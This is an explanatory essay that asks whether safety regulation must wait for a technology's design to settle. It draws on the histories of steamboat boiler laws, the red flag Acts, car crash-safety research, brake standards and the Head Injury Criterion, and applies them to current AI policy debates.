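# Writing safety rules before a technology has settled: the airbag, the early car and AI

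## The argument that safety rules must wait for the technology

Governments set safety rules for most machines that can kill people, such as boilers, cars, aircraft and reactors, but the rules have usually come after the machine. Americans had been driving cars for about seventy years by 1966, when Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for them. Airbags, the cushions that inflate in front of a car's occupants in a crash, became compulsory in every new American car only in the late 1990s. People disagree about whether rules have to come this late or whether the delay is a failure. The dispute has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), because legislators are now writing rules for systems whose design changes from year to year.

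The question is whether a regulator can say what a technology must do to be safe while its basic design is still open, or whether such early rules miss the danger and lock in the wrong design. A technology counts as immature while its main design, uses or dangers remain unsettled.

Whether a safety rule must wait for the technology to settle depends largely on the kind of rule. A design standard prescribes a part or a construction, such as a belt at every front seat. A performance standard sets a result that the product must achieve in a test, such as a limit on the force on a dummy's chest in a crash, and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. A process standard tells the maker how to find, record and manage risks, whatever the product's design.

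### The premises

The case for waiting turns up more often as a remark about cars or aeroplanes than as a worked-out argument. Written out, it has five premises:

1. A safety rule must name features of the technology it covers.
2. Those features are unknown until one design has won.
3. Rules are hard to change once a government has made them.
4. So an early rule either misses the danger or favours a worse design.
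5. The harm done while waiting is small, or people can repair it.

The conclusion is that governments should wait to write safety rules until the design settles. The claim that early rules misfire is meant to follow from the three lines above it. The premise about harm is also needed, because without it, waiting could still be worse than having bad early rules.

In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate recorded in late 2025, the American policy analyst Dean Ball defended the idea that a rule must name features of the technology. Ball was the main staff drafter of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. He pointed out that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for affirmative statements about an aeroplane's parts, such as that the metal in a turbine has a certain chemistry and that this chemistry conforms to a technical standard, rather than for proof that the aeroplane will never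 crash. He asked what the equivalent statements would be for an AI system whose uses are extremely general. The US Steamboat Act of 1838 gives his argument some support. It required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe without defining "safe", and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) counts that vagueness among the reasons the Act did so little good.

But Ball added that turbine makers also face rules about risk management inside the company, including who serves as the designated risk officer. These are process standards, and they don't mention any feature of a turbine. Ball has proposed something similar for AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. So the premise is close to true of design standards, doubtful for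 performance standards (which need a test but not a detailed design) and false of process standards. This doesn't settle whether a process standard achieves much when nobody yet knows the danger.

The premise that rules are hard to change has better evidence behind it. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, describe how even a badly designed statute stays on the books because businesses reorganize around it and the people who do the compliance work gain an interest in keeping it. Agency regulations are supposed to be easier to revise, but Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that in practice they are not, because American rulemaking has become so laborious and so open to legal challenge that agencies avoid it. Administrative lawyers call this ossification. Dickinson and Frazier conclude that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly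 than by delaying too long, and would leave most of the work to courts applying ordinary liability law.

Slow rulemaking is also a reason to start early. If an agency needs years to finish a rule and begins only after the design has settled, millions of people will already have the product by the time the rule is finished.

### Four states of a technology

How much a regulator can know depends on how far the technology has come, and "early" covers several quite different situations. It helps to separate four:

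- Not yet built: nobody has a working example, though somebody may have a drawing.
- Built in rival forms: several designs work, and they compete for buyers.
- Main design settled, dangers unmeasured: makers copy one another, but nobody has studied how the product hurts people.
- In wide use: the product is everywhere and there are accident records to learn from.

A technology settles when one of several rival forms wins and later makers copy it. William Abernathy and James Utterback, who studied innovation in the 1970s, called the winning form the dominant design.

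American makers built about 4,200 cars in 1900, and steam and electric cars together outnumbered petrol cars by more than three to one. A legislator who wanted to make cars safe by regulating their construction would reasonably have started with boilers. Such a rule would have covered steam cars, the most popular type on sale, but not the petrol cars that displaced them over the following decade or so. The case for waiting is strongest here, because nobody knew which features later cars would have, and an informed guess would have been wrong.

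By 1966 the car was in wide use, its layout had been stable for decades, and crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. A defender of waiting need not object to a safety law at that point, but the country took a long time to reach it. Americans already owned more than 20 million cars by the end of the 1920s, yet systematic study of how crashes injure the people inside came only after the Second World War. For a generation, the dangers of a widely used machine went largely unmeasured. A settled design and a large market did not produce knowledge of those dangers on their own, because somebody had to collect it and for a long time nobody had much reason to.

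The airbag of 1969 is harder to classify. In July of that year, the US Department of Transportation proposed to require inflatable restraints in cars. Inventors had patented the idea in the early 1950s and engineers had prototypes, but no car on sale had an airbag, and the best ways to sense a crash and fill the bag were still undecided. The device was somewhere between not yet built and built in rival forms. But cars had been in wide use for forty years, and researchers had documented well the danger that the airbag was meant to reduce, which was that occupants without belts would hit the inside of the car. The product, the danger and the remedy were therefore at three different stages. The premise about unknown features does not distinguish between them, but a regulator can understand a danger before being able to describe the remedy.

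### Two claims inside the airbag example

When the airbag comes up in arguments about timing, it can carry either of two claims.

One argument for waiting is that nobody in 1900 could have required airbags. This is true, because an airbag needs a sensor that can tell a crash from a pothole within a few hundredths of a second and a way to fill the bag before the occupant has moved far, and both were decades away. But this doesn't rule out other requirements for the car or its driver, and some early motoring laws did impose them.

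The other claim is about a rule from around 1970. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US federal vehicle safety standards, ordered that cars protect their occupants in a crash without the occupants having to do anything. Engineers call a device that does this a passive restraint. No car then on sale had one that would meet the order. This made the order a technology-forcing rule, one that demands a result no existing product can achieve.

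These claims need different evidence. Only the record of the airbag rule can show whether a demand made in 1970 hurried a good device along or pushed a bad one into cars. What was impossible in 1900 has no bearing on that question. The regulator did not wait in the case of the airbag, and anyone who cites that case as proof that regulators have to wait should address this.

### The comparison in the debate over AI

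Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the best-known comparison of this kind in 2023. In June, as TechSpot reported, he likened worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when turbojets "were not invented yet". Frank Whittle had filed a British patent for one in January 1930, but his first engine did not run until 1937. In October, LeCun told the Financial Times that regulating leading-edge AI models would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925. He said debate about existential risk was premature "until we have a design for a system" that could rival a cat at learning.

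That was a judgement about the AI of 2023, and it treated dangerous AI as something not yet built. Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* objected at the time that LeCun was ignoring harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation and bias in image generators. "AI" therefore covered both systems in use and systems still to be built. By 2025 Ball, a sceptic of regulation, thought that models were arguably already better than the average person at many cognitive tasks.

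A regulator in 1925, the year in LeCun's comparison, could not have written rules for jets but could have written rules for aviation. In 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, under which the Department of Commerce licensed pilots and certified aircraft as airworthy. When jet airliners entered service in the 1950s, they came under a certification system that was already a generation old.

Others have used the same examples. Jon Decker, president of the Viante Foundation, wrote in RealClearMarkets in November 2023 that government could never have imagined the modern seat belt, which a Volvo engineer, Nils Bohlin, designed about five decades after the Model T. He argues that trial and error makes products safer and that regulators slow the trials down. The economist John Cochrane wrote in 2026, in the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, that early aeroplanes were dangerous but nobody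 asked regulators "to tell Orville Wright which way to put the flaps". The Wrights' first aeroplane had no flaps, which if anything strengthens Cochrane's point. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, starts from the laws that made a man with a red flag walk in front of each car, which held the car to walking pace.

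Decker is right about invention, but his point proves less about regulation than he wants. A government can require seat belts without having invented them, or it can require that people survive a crash and leave a company like Volvo to work out how. Third Bit's blog post *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the seat belt. Bohlin had his design by the end of the 1950s, and Volvo let every manufacturer use the patent for free. The United States still did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, a delay that ignorance of the remedy cannot explain.

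### Ball's version: early rules and path dependence

Ball made the general case for waiting at more length in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, whose podcast often covers AI risk. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, meaning that an early choice narrows the later ones. He doubts that anyone yet knows enough about the technology's shape or economics, such as whether AI companies will end up resembling utilities or Standard Oil. He thinks governments can take small steps now, but that large ones risk locking society into an arrangement nobody would have chosen.

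Ball's first example is open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. If a few AI companies become enormously powerful, freely available models might be a useful check on them, and a strict early rule might drive those models out. He also allows that open models might turn out to be terrible. He does not claim to know which will happen, and he worries that lawmakers will settle the question before anyone knows the answer.

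A second example is closer to the car of 1900. AI developers want systems that pick up new skills on the job, and Ball described two ways they might get them. The brute-force way is to let the model consult a vast amount of text as it works, perhaps 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while the model itself stays the same. The other is an algorithm that lets the model change its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Ball thinks the first would leave the task of governing AI much as it is, but the second would bring a whole different set of risks. The model that inspectors tested in January might no longer be the model in use in March. A rule written for one design could fail badly under the other.

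Ball himself, however, came to support a safety law before the technology had settled. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, but a year later supported its milder successor, SB 53. Part of his explanation is that OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, about a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, and its abilities changed his view of how soon serious risks might come. He now saw the danger more clearly, but the design question he cares about, how models will learn on the job, was still open. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, argued that the situation is always changing, so a government that waits for it to settle may wait until the harm has arrived.

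How much that matters depends on whether the harm done in the meantime can be repaired, a premise that comparisons with cars and aeroplanes tend to leave unstated. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, puts American deaths from cars at about four million since 1899, and notes that the first airmail service killed 32 of its roughly 230 pilots. Only some of the road deaths can be attributed to waiting, since the total includes more than half a century under federal safety standards, and cars still killed 39,254 Americans in 2024. Even so, the harm was repairable only in the sense that the country survived the losses and learned from them. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns against building superintelligent AI before anyone can show it is controllable, accepts that approach for cars but rejects it for superintelligence, where he thinks a single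 mistake could be the last.

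## What early lawmakers could and could not have required of the car

Congress tried to make steamboats safe long before it regulated cars. Steamboats began carrying paying passengers on the Hudson River in 1807, and by 1816 people were dying in boiler accidents. Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838, 1852 and 1871. The first law failed badly and the second mostly worked, so they are a useful test of the premise that nobody can know what to require until one design has become standard.

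### Three steamboat laws

The U.S. *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law in July 1838, about ten weeks after the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed roughly 150 people. It required federal judges to appoint inspectors, who examined each boat's hull once a year and its boilers every six months. Parts of the Act were exact. A steamer of up to 200 tons on the Great Lakes or at sea had to carry two boats that could each hold twenty people, and crews had to steer with iron rods or chains instead of ropes. But for boilers, the inspector only had to give an opinion on whether they were "sound and fit for use".

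The Act set no test for soundness. The boat's owner paid the inspector five dollars a visit, which was the inspector's only pay for the job. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe the inspections as often perfunctory when not fraudulent. They consider even a thorough visual inspection of a boiler nearly useless without a pressure test.

An unsettled design can't explain this failure. By the end of the 1830s, boats on the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened, had converged on one layout: a simple high-pressure engine fed by a row of long cylindrical boilers. Congress could also have drawn on good advice. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, a panel in Philadelphia recommended in 1817 testing boilers as gunmakers tested barrels and fitting each boat with two safety valves, one of them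 locked so the crew could not tamper with it. Pennsylvania's legislature ignored the panel.

After another bad explosion in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one, and blew up others in a quarry. They found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, although one respected engineer had held that the water flashed into steam and burst the boiler. They also made a boiler explode by feeding steam into it slowly, contrary to rivermen's belief that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The institute sent Congress its report in 1836, with proposals for inspection and for minimum standards for safety devices. Two years later Congress adopted inspection but set no standard for a boiler to meet.

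In 1852 the U.S. Congress added the missing test by requiring inspectors to fill each high-pressure boiler with water once a year and pump it up to one and a half times its permitted working pressure. A new boiler of the standard size, 42 inches across with walls a quarter of an inch thick, was allowed to work at up to 110 pounds per square inch, so it had to hold 165 in the test. Because water barely compresses, a weak boiler leaks or splits in such a test instead of exploding. The Act also let inspectors lock one safety valve away from the crew, required makers to stamp boiler iron with its quality, and required engineers and pilots to hold licences.

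Langlois and colleagues used estimates of travel on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860 to measure the effects of both laws. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act and a large one from the 1852 Act. Explosions fell from about eight per billion miles travelled by passengers and crew in the five years up to 1852 to about two in the following eight years. But explosions had been getting rarer since the 1820s, as pumps, gauges and ironwork improved. The rate was 77 per cent below the level projected from the earlier trend in 1853, but only 42 per cent below it by 1860. The 1852 Act seems to have brought forward an improvement that was already partly on its way, saving people who would otherwise have died in the 1850s.

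One part of the programme went wrong in the way a defender of waiting would expect. The Treasury, which ran the inspections, adopted the patented Evans safety guard, which used an alloy that melted when a boiler overheated. Bernhardt (2008) recounts in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* that the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of boats by 1855, although it apparently did not work well. Steamboat engineers called it "humbug" and resisted it until its use ended in the early 1860s. The law kept the pressure test, which any strong enough boiler could pass.

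A test also needs someone to enforce it. The 1852 Act was in force in 1865 when the *Sultana*, overloaded and running on a badly patched boiler, exploded near Memphis. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* estimates that more than 1,700 people died. In *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* (1871), the U.S. Congress extended the stricter regime to steamers that carried only freight and gave a board of supervising inspectors more power to write detailed rules. The 1871 Act also made room for an immature technology by letting owners apply for a special licence to try a new way of burning petroleum for power, on proof that it was safe.

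### The red flag laws

Britain's road laws of the same period are the standard example of early rules that went wrong. Parliament wrote them for traction engines, steam-powered machines that hauled heavy loads, could weigh twelve to fourteen tons and shared narrow lanes with horses. An Act of 1861 limited the engines to 10 miles an hour on open roads and 5 in towns. In 1865 Parliament cut the limits to 4 and 2 miles an hour and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag.

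Traction engines had already killed people, but the parliamentary debate that *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reconstructs suggests that members were guessing at the details. Some wanted the walker to stay at least a hundred yards ahead of the engine, others at most a hundred, and others proposed sixty as a minimum or a maximum. One member, Mr Ayrton, thought engines would obstruct London's traffic less at ten miles an hour than at two.

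Parliament softened the law in 1878. It let local authorities decide whether to require the flag and let the walker come within twenty yards of the engine, but the vehicle still had to keep to walking pace. The law already covered petrol cars when they appeared in the late 1880s, because it applied to any road locomotive "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power". A one-ton car therefore needed a walker just as a traction engine did. In 1896 Parliament freed vehicles under three tons from these rules and allowed them up to 14 miles an hour.

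This record supports the case for waiting less than people suppose. That case holds that early rules go wrong by specifying features of a design that later loses, but the 1865 Act specified hardly any features. It caused trouble because Parliament was worried about very heavy machines but regulated everything that moved without an animal. A weight limit like the one Parliament adopted in 1896 would have avoided most of the trouble if it had been in the 1865 Act.

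People seldom give evidence for the common claim that the Acts lost Britain its lead in carmaking. *Boiler Wrecks* reports the view that a three-decade delay gave the lead to France, Germany and the United States, but explicitly does not try to prove it. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) adds that many more people were hurt after the repeal because they had only ever seen cars move at walking pace, but gives no figures.

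The Acts could plausibly have delayed British petrol cars by a few years, but not by three decades. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886 and French firms were selling cars from about 1891, so by the time of the British repeal in 1896, the Acts can have held British carmakers back by ten years at most, and by about five compared with the French. The United States had no national law of this kind, yet the Duryea brothers, usually counted as the first Americans to build petrol cars in series, also started only in 1896. A lasting loss is much harder to see, since by 1913 British factories were making about 34,000 vehicles a year, fewer than the French but more than the Germans. The Acts may have done more harm to light steam carriages, which a few British engineers were building around 1860, though nobody can say whether those would have found buyers.

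### What American states asked of drivers

States and towns were responsible for roads in the United States, so they also made the first motor laws. Carmakers disliked the resulting patchwork of rules. In *Safety Sells*, a history of airbag regulation, Albaum (2005) notes that the carmakers' association and the American Automobile Association lobbied hard for national regulation in the first decade of the twentieth century, but Congress saw no need for it.

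In 1894 Vermont copied the British rule that a person must walk ahead of the vehicle, then dropped it two years later. In 1901 New York began registering cars, and Connecticut set speed limits of 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 outside them. Massachusetts began licensing drivers in 1903. Most of these rules governed who could drive and how fast, and had little to do with how cars were built.

There were exceptions that bear on the premise about unknown features. By 1904 New York required every car to have "good and sufficient brakes", a horn or bell, and lamps at night, white in front and red behind. British regulations of the same year were more precise, requiring two independent brakes, each able to lock two wheels on the same axle or stop the car just as well. That is close to a performance standard, and lawmakers wrote it while steam, electric and petrol cars were all still on sale.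 They didn't have to know which engine would become standard, because any car has to stop and be visible in the dark.

New York's requirement for "good and sufficient" brakes was as vague as the word "sound" in the 1838 steamboat law, but it did less harm because a policeman could see a car fail to stop, while nobody could see a weak plate inside a boiler.

None of these laws dealt with what happens to the people inside a car when it crashes, and for decades hardly anyone thought of that as something a law could deal with.

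### The second collision

The accepted view between the wars was that drivers caused accidents and that cars were already as safe as their makers could build them. Police, driving teachers and safety associations therefore tried to improve drivers and roads. President Roosevelt appointed the Accident Prevention Conference in 1936. In its first report, the conference argued that engineering would protect drivers from their own folly better than law enforcement could, and it called for lower speeds, better lights and safer bodies. It asked carmakers to make these changes voluntarily, and they ignored the request. About 40,000 Americans died on the roads in 1937.

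A few doctors had begun to look at the inside of the car. Claire Straith, a plastic surgeon in Detroit, repaired the faces of people who had struck dashboards. He fitted seat belts to his own car, designed a padded dashboard and interested Walter Chrysler, whose company gave the 1937 Dodge safer knobs and handles. Studebaker did something similar in 1939. After the war, the established makers dropped the subject.

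The idea behind Straith's padding is that a crash involves two collisions. The car hits something and stops, but the people in it keep moving at the car's old speed until something stops them too, usually the steering wheel, the dashboard, the windscreen or the road outside. By the early 1960s, William Haddon and James Goddard, two public health physicians, were calling this later impact the "second collision". If the second collision causes the injuries, a designer can save lives without preventing crashes.

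How badly a crash injures someone depends mostly on the distance over which the body stops. The average deceleration is *v*²/2*d*, where *v* is the speed and *d* the stopping distance. If a car hits a wall at 30 miles an hour, a belted driver stops with the car over perhaps 60 centimetres, as its front crumples and the belt stretches, at about 15 times the acceleration of gravity (15 g). An unbelted driver hits the dashboard still moving at 30 miles an hour and stops in perhaps 5 centimetres, at more than 180 g, with the force concentrated on a small patch of skull or chest. Padding lengthens the stopping distance a little and spreads the force, but a belt does much more of both.

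Researchers still had to show that a person could survive a sudden stop if the forces on the body were well controlled. Hugh DeHaven had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know why. In 1942 he published a study of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet, and concluded that the body can take about 200 g for a very short time if the force acts across it instead of along its length. He thought that better structures could therefore reduce injuries "within wide limits" in both aircraft and cars. John Stapp, an Air Force medical researcher, tested the body's tolerance for sudden stops on animals and volunteers, including himself. In 1954 he rode a rocket sled whose deceleration reached about 46 g, and he recovered.

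DeHaven's wartime project at Cornell's medical school turned to cars after the war and helped the Indiana State Police record what happened in crashes. The project's 1952 report found that in most fatal rural crashes somebody was thrown from the car, and that doors, steering assemblies and windscreens accounted for most deaths among people who stayed inside. DeHaven told automotive engineers that year that Americans accepted a level of safety for their families on a par with "shipping fragile valuable objects loose inside a container".

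### From the seat belt to the 1966 Act

Manufacturers adopted some of the remedies without any law requiring them. After another Cornell report linked deaths to doors that burst open, in 1954, they began fitting stronger latches. Ford and Chrysler offered seat belts as options in 1955, and Ford built its 1956 advertising around safety and also offered padded dashboards. Buyers wanted far more belts than Ford had planned for. But Chevrolet outsold Ford by a wide margin early in that model year, Ford quietly changed its advertising, and much of the industry concluded that safety does not sell. Albaum notes that some Ford executives thought the company would have sold even fewer cars without the campaign.

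Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 18 in the mid-1920s to 6 in 1957 with no federal standard for cars, a record that defenders of waiting can cite. Better roads and more experienced drivers probably contributed, along with better cars. But the rate fell by only 8 per cent in the ten years to 1967, and because people were driving more, yearly deaths rose from 38,000 in 1960 to 53,000 in 1966. In the ten years after 1967, with federal standards in place, the rate fell by 39 per cent, although the national 55-mile-an-hour speed limit of 1974 must account for part of that.

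Doctors asked for a law well before they got one. In 1955 the American Medical Association urged the president to seek a national body to regulate car construction. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, held hearings the next year and spent eight years getting a bill passed that set safety requirements only for cars the federal government bought. The states pushed harder on seat belts. After New York passed a law on them, the big manufacturers agreed to build belt anchorages into their 1962 models, and from January 1964 they fitted lap belts in front seats as standard.

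Congress acted quickly once the subject reached television. At Senate hearings in July 1965, Robert Kennedy asked the heads of General Motors how much the company had spent on safety research the year before. They first answered $1.2 million, against profits of $1.7 billion, though the company later put the figure at $193 million. That winter Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had helped prepare the hearings, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which brought DeHaven's and Stapp's work to a large audience. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, was caught, and had to apologize before a Senate subcommittee. Both houses passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966.

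The Act required the government to issue safety standards for new cars, which had to be "practicable" and objective performance standards. Manufacturers had asked for performance standards as early as 1959 because they did not want the government to design their cars. Nothing in the record of the debate clearly encouraged the government to demand devices that did not yet exist. The first standards took effect in 1968, among them Standard 208, which at first required only seat belts.

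### The dates side by side

| Protection | When the idea and the parts existed | When American law required it |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Before 1900, on carriages and bicycles | By 1904 in New York |
| Lamps | Before 1900, on carriages | By 1904 in New York |
| Laminated safety glass | Patented in 1909; in ordinary cars by the late 1920s | Some states in the mid-1930s; nationally in 1968 |
| Padded dashboard | 1930s | Nationally in 1968 |
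| Lap belt | In aircraft by the First World War; a Ford and Chrysler option in 1955 | Some states in the early 1960s; nationally in 1968 |
| Airbag | Patent application in 1952; fast inflation still unsolved in 1966 | Nationally in 1997 |

Lawmakers could not have required an airbag in 1900, or even in 1950. Ford was working on one by 1957 but apparently got no further than identifying the main problems, which were how to trigger the bag and fill it within 40 milliseconds. In 1966 Carl Clark, who had worked on airbags for NASA, showed a House committee a film of one protecting a dummy, but he said engineers still had to work out how to inflate and deflate it quickly enough.

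Whether early lawmakers could have required the lap belt is harder to judge. Nader thought that carmakers should have introduced it in the 1920s and had something better by the early 1950s. The later date is too optimistic, given the state of the airbag at the time. The parts for a lap belt did exist in the 1920s, since it needs only webbing, a buckle and a bolt, and pilots already wore them. But a legislator then had no figures on how crashes killed people and could not have answered a carmaker who said that belts would trap passengers in burning wrecks. Measured from the Indiana findings of 1952, the delay before the national rule was sixteen years instead of about fifty.

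Congress had less excuse for taking until the 1960s to act on safety glass and padding. Surgeons in the 1930s could already see the facial injuries that windscreens and dashboard knobs caused, manufacturers had the materials for both remedies, and neither remedy depended on the type of engine.

An earlier generation could have collected even the missing figures on crash deaths. The Indiana study relied on police officers recording who had been thrown out of the car and what the other occupants had hit. A state could have ordered its police to do that in 1925, before anyone had decided what to require of the car.

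## What a safety rule can refer to while the design is unsettled

The first premise of the case for waiting is that a safety rule must name features of the technology it covers. Brakes are a convenient test of this premise because any car has to stop, and lawmakers have tried to ensure this in several quite different ways. The table compares five kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Applied to brakes | What the regulator must know beforehand | How it can fail |
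|---|---|---|---|
| Design standard | Every car must have hydraulic brakes | Which brake works best, and that no better one is coming | It blocks a better brake, or a car has the part and still stops badly |
| Performance standard | A car must stop within 70 metres from 100 km/h | What to measure, how to test it and how the test relates to crashes | Makers build for the test track, and roads are different |
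| Process standard | The maker must test its brakes, keep records and correct faults | What competent testing looks like | The maker keeps good records and overlooks the real danger |
| Duty not to cause a named harm | No car may injure anyone because its brakes failed | Which harm matters and how to recognize its cause | Nobody can check it before the car is on the road |
| Liability after the fact | A maker pays when its carelessness over brakes injures someone | Almost nothing, since courts decide case by case | The victim can't prove the cause, or the maker can't pay |

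To write a design standard, regulators must know which design will win. The other kinds of rule don't require that, but each requires some other knowledge that regulators may also lack when a technology is new.

Regulators often combine rules that require a result with rules that name a device. In March 1995, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Stopping Distance Requirements* set maximum stopping distances for heavy vehicles with air brakes. On the same day, the agency required those vehicles to have antilock brakes to prevent loss of control during braking. These brakes keep the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer. Naming the device carried little risk because antilock brakes had been on sale for years.

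Liability is at the other extreme. Dickinson defends it because general law, such as the duty to compensate people for harm, names no technology and so does not go out of date when a technology changes. In 1916, for example, New York's highest court needed no specific rule about wheels to hold Buick liable to a driver whose wheel had collapsed. Buick was liable because it could have found the defective wood by inspecting it.

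Courts were much slower to deal with the second collision. As late as 1966, a federal appeals court held in a case against General Motors that a carmaker had no duty to design a car that was safe to crash in. Another appeals court took the opposite view in 1968. Liability had existed throughout the car's history, but it did little about a danger that judges did not consider the carmaker's responsibility.

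Liability also has a limit, which Ball accepts even though he would normally start with it. In Shapira's debate, he imagined someone using an AI model to start a pandemic that did a hundred trillion dollars of damage. A lawsuit would bankrupt the developer and still leave most of the loss uncompensated.

### The pedal inside the stopping distance

The federal brake standard for cars and other light vehicles is mostly a performance standard. With cool brakes, a car must stop within 70 metres from 100 km/h, an average deceleration of about 0.56 g. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* also sets the test conditions: air between 0 and 40 °C, wind of no more than 5 metres a second, a dry surface with a specified grip, and almost no slope. Where the standard gives a range, the car must pass at every point in that range.

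NHTSA created this standard in 1995 to replace, for passenger cars, an older one whose title named a technology (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Hydraulic Brake Systems; Passenger Car Brake Systems*, 1995). The new standard still included some design requirements. The parking brake must work by friction and stay engaged by purely mechanical means. More importantly, the standard measures stopping distance from the moment force reaches the brake control, which the driver must work by foot. This would hardly have seemed like a design choice in 1995, when every car had a driver.

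In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for driverless cars that have no manual controls, partly because a passenger who pressed the pedal could interfere with the automated driving. Ganesh Shete, a vehicle safety specialist writing in Automotive Testing Technology International, points out that the proposal would not change the required stopping distances. The car must still stop within 70 metres, and with hot brakes at least one of two consecutive stops must be within 89 metres.

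In brake tests, laboratories used to measure how hard a foot pressed the pedal, but engineers have not agreed on which electronic signal is equivalent to a driver slamming on the brakes. NHTSA's proposal would let each maker specify the signal. The car's software may also raise the brake pressure as the brakes heat up and lose grip, and the proposal doesn't settle whether that software should be running during the test.

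The brake standard did depend on a feature of the car, as the premise predicts, but the effect was modest. The pedal clause needed an amendment after 31 years, but the 70-metre limit didn't. A more serious gap is that the test begins when the car receives the command to brake, so a driverless car could pass and still hit a pedestrian its sensors had missed. With a human driver, licensing and traffic law covered that danger.

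### Scoring a blow to the head

It is obvious why a car should stop quickly. It is much less obvious how to decide from a crash test whether a person would have survived. For the head, American regulators use the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a score that engineers calculate from the acceleration of a dummy's head:

HIC = the maximum, over all time windows from *t*₁ to *t*₂, of (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × [average acceleration in g]^2.5

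A computer calculates the score for every time window up to a permitted length and keeps the highest. Suppose the head decelerates at a constant 60 g for 36 milliseconds. Then 60^2.5 is about 27,885, and multiplying by the duration in seconds, 0.036, gives 1,004, just over the traditional limit of 1,000. Because deceleration is raised to the power of 2.5, it affects the score much more than duration does. A head that decelerates at 120 g reaches the same score in about 6.4 milliseconds.

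The measure grew out of 1950s experiments at Wayne State University in Detroit, in which researchers blew air onto the exposed membrane around animals' brains. According to *Towards clinical management of traumatic brain injury*, the animals could tolerate a higher pressure if it lasted only a very short time.

*Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint Systems* (Kleinberger, Sun and colleagues, 1998) describes how researchers next dropped the embalmed heads of cadavers, forehead first, onto hard flat surfaces and treated a cracked skull as a sign of concussion. By 1963 they had combined these results with data from animals, human volunteers and hospital patients into a single curve of tolerable acceleration against time. The engineer Gadd fitted a formula to the curve in 1966, and the engineer Versace revised the formula in 1971 to use average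 acceleration. NHTSA proposed its own version for Standard 208 in 1972.

A head could still be injured at a score below the limit of 1,000. Kleinberger and colleagues report a risk curve, based on 54 head impacts, that gives a 47 per cent chance of skull fracture at a score of 1,000. One skull in the data fractured at 450, and another did not fracture at 2,351. By the late 1990s carmakers were well below the limit, with dummies in 34 compliance tests averaging a little over 300.

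NHTSA chose the length of the window partly by judging how many cars should fail. Its *Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint Systems – II* (1999) explains that the original rule set no maximum length. By 1986 volunteer tests had shown that long decelerations seldom caused injury, which was a reason to use a short window. But a window of 17 milliseconds would have cut the failure rate in the available tests from 46 to 35 per cent, and the agency did not want to relax the rule that far without also lowering the limit, so it settled on 36 milliseconds.

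In 1999 NHTSA proposed a window of 15 milliseconds with a limit of 700, and Standard 208 now uses that version in its newer tests. For a constant deceleration lasting 15 milliseconds, the new limit allows about 74 g, where the old one allowed 85. The new version is looser for constant decelerations longer than about 21 milliseconds, because time beyond 15 milliseconds adds nothing to the score. The 60 g example that narrowly failed before now scores only 418. NHTSA described the new version as equally stringent for long events, which can be true of a deceleration with a pronounced peak but not of a constant one.

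HIC also leaves out rotation, although a head that twists sharply can suffer brain damage without hitting anything hard. Newman, in *Head Injury Criteria in Automotive Crash Testing*, concluded that the concept was invalid because researchers could find no general relation between the head's motion and the injury inside it. The score is a poor guide to milder injuries too. *A biomechanical study of neck strength and impact dynamics on head and neck injury parameters* cites research that found concussion in most athletes at a 15-millisecond score of only 250.

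The limit of 1,000 was for a dummy the size of an average man. Engineers had to scale it to set one for a one-year-old, and Kleinberger and colleagues tried three methods. Adjusting for head size alone gave a limit of 1,344. Also accounting for the softness of infant skull bone gave 138. Replacing that bone measure with the strength of tendon, as a substitute for the seams between an infant's skull bones, gave 659, and they proposed 660. Engineers could calculate a limit from theory, but the result varied almost tenfold depending on which assumption they chose.

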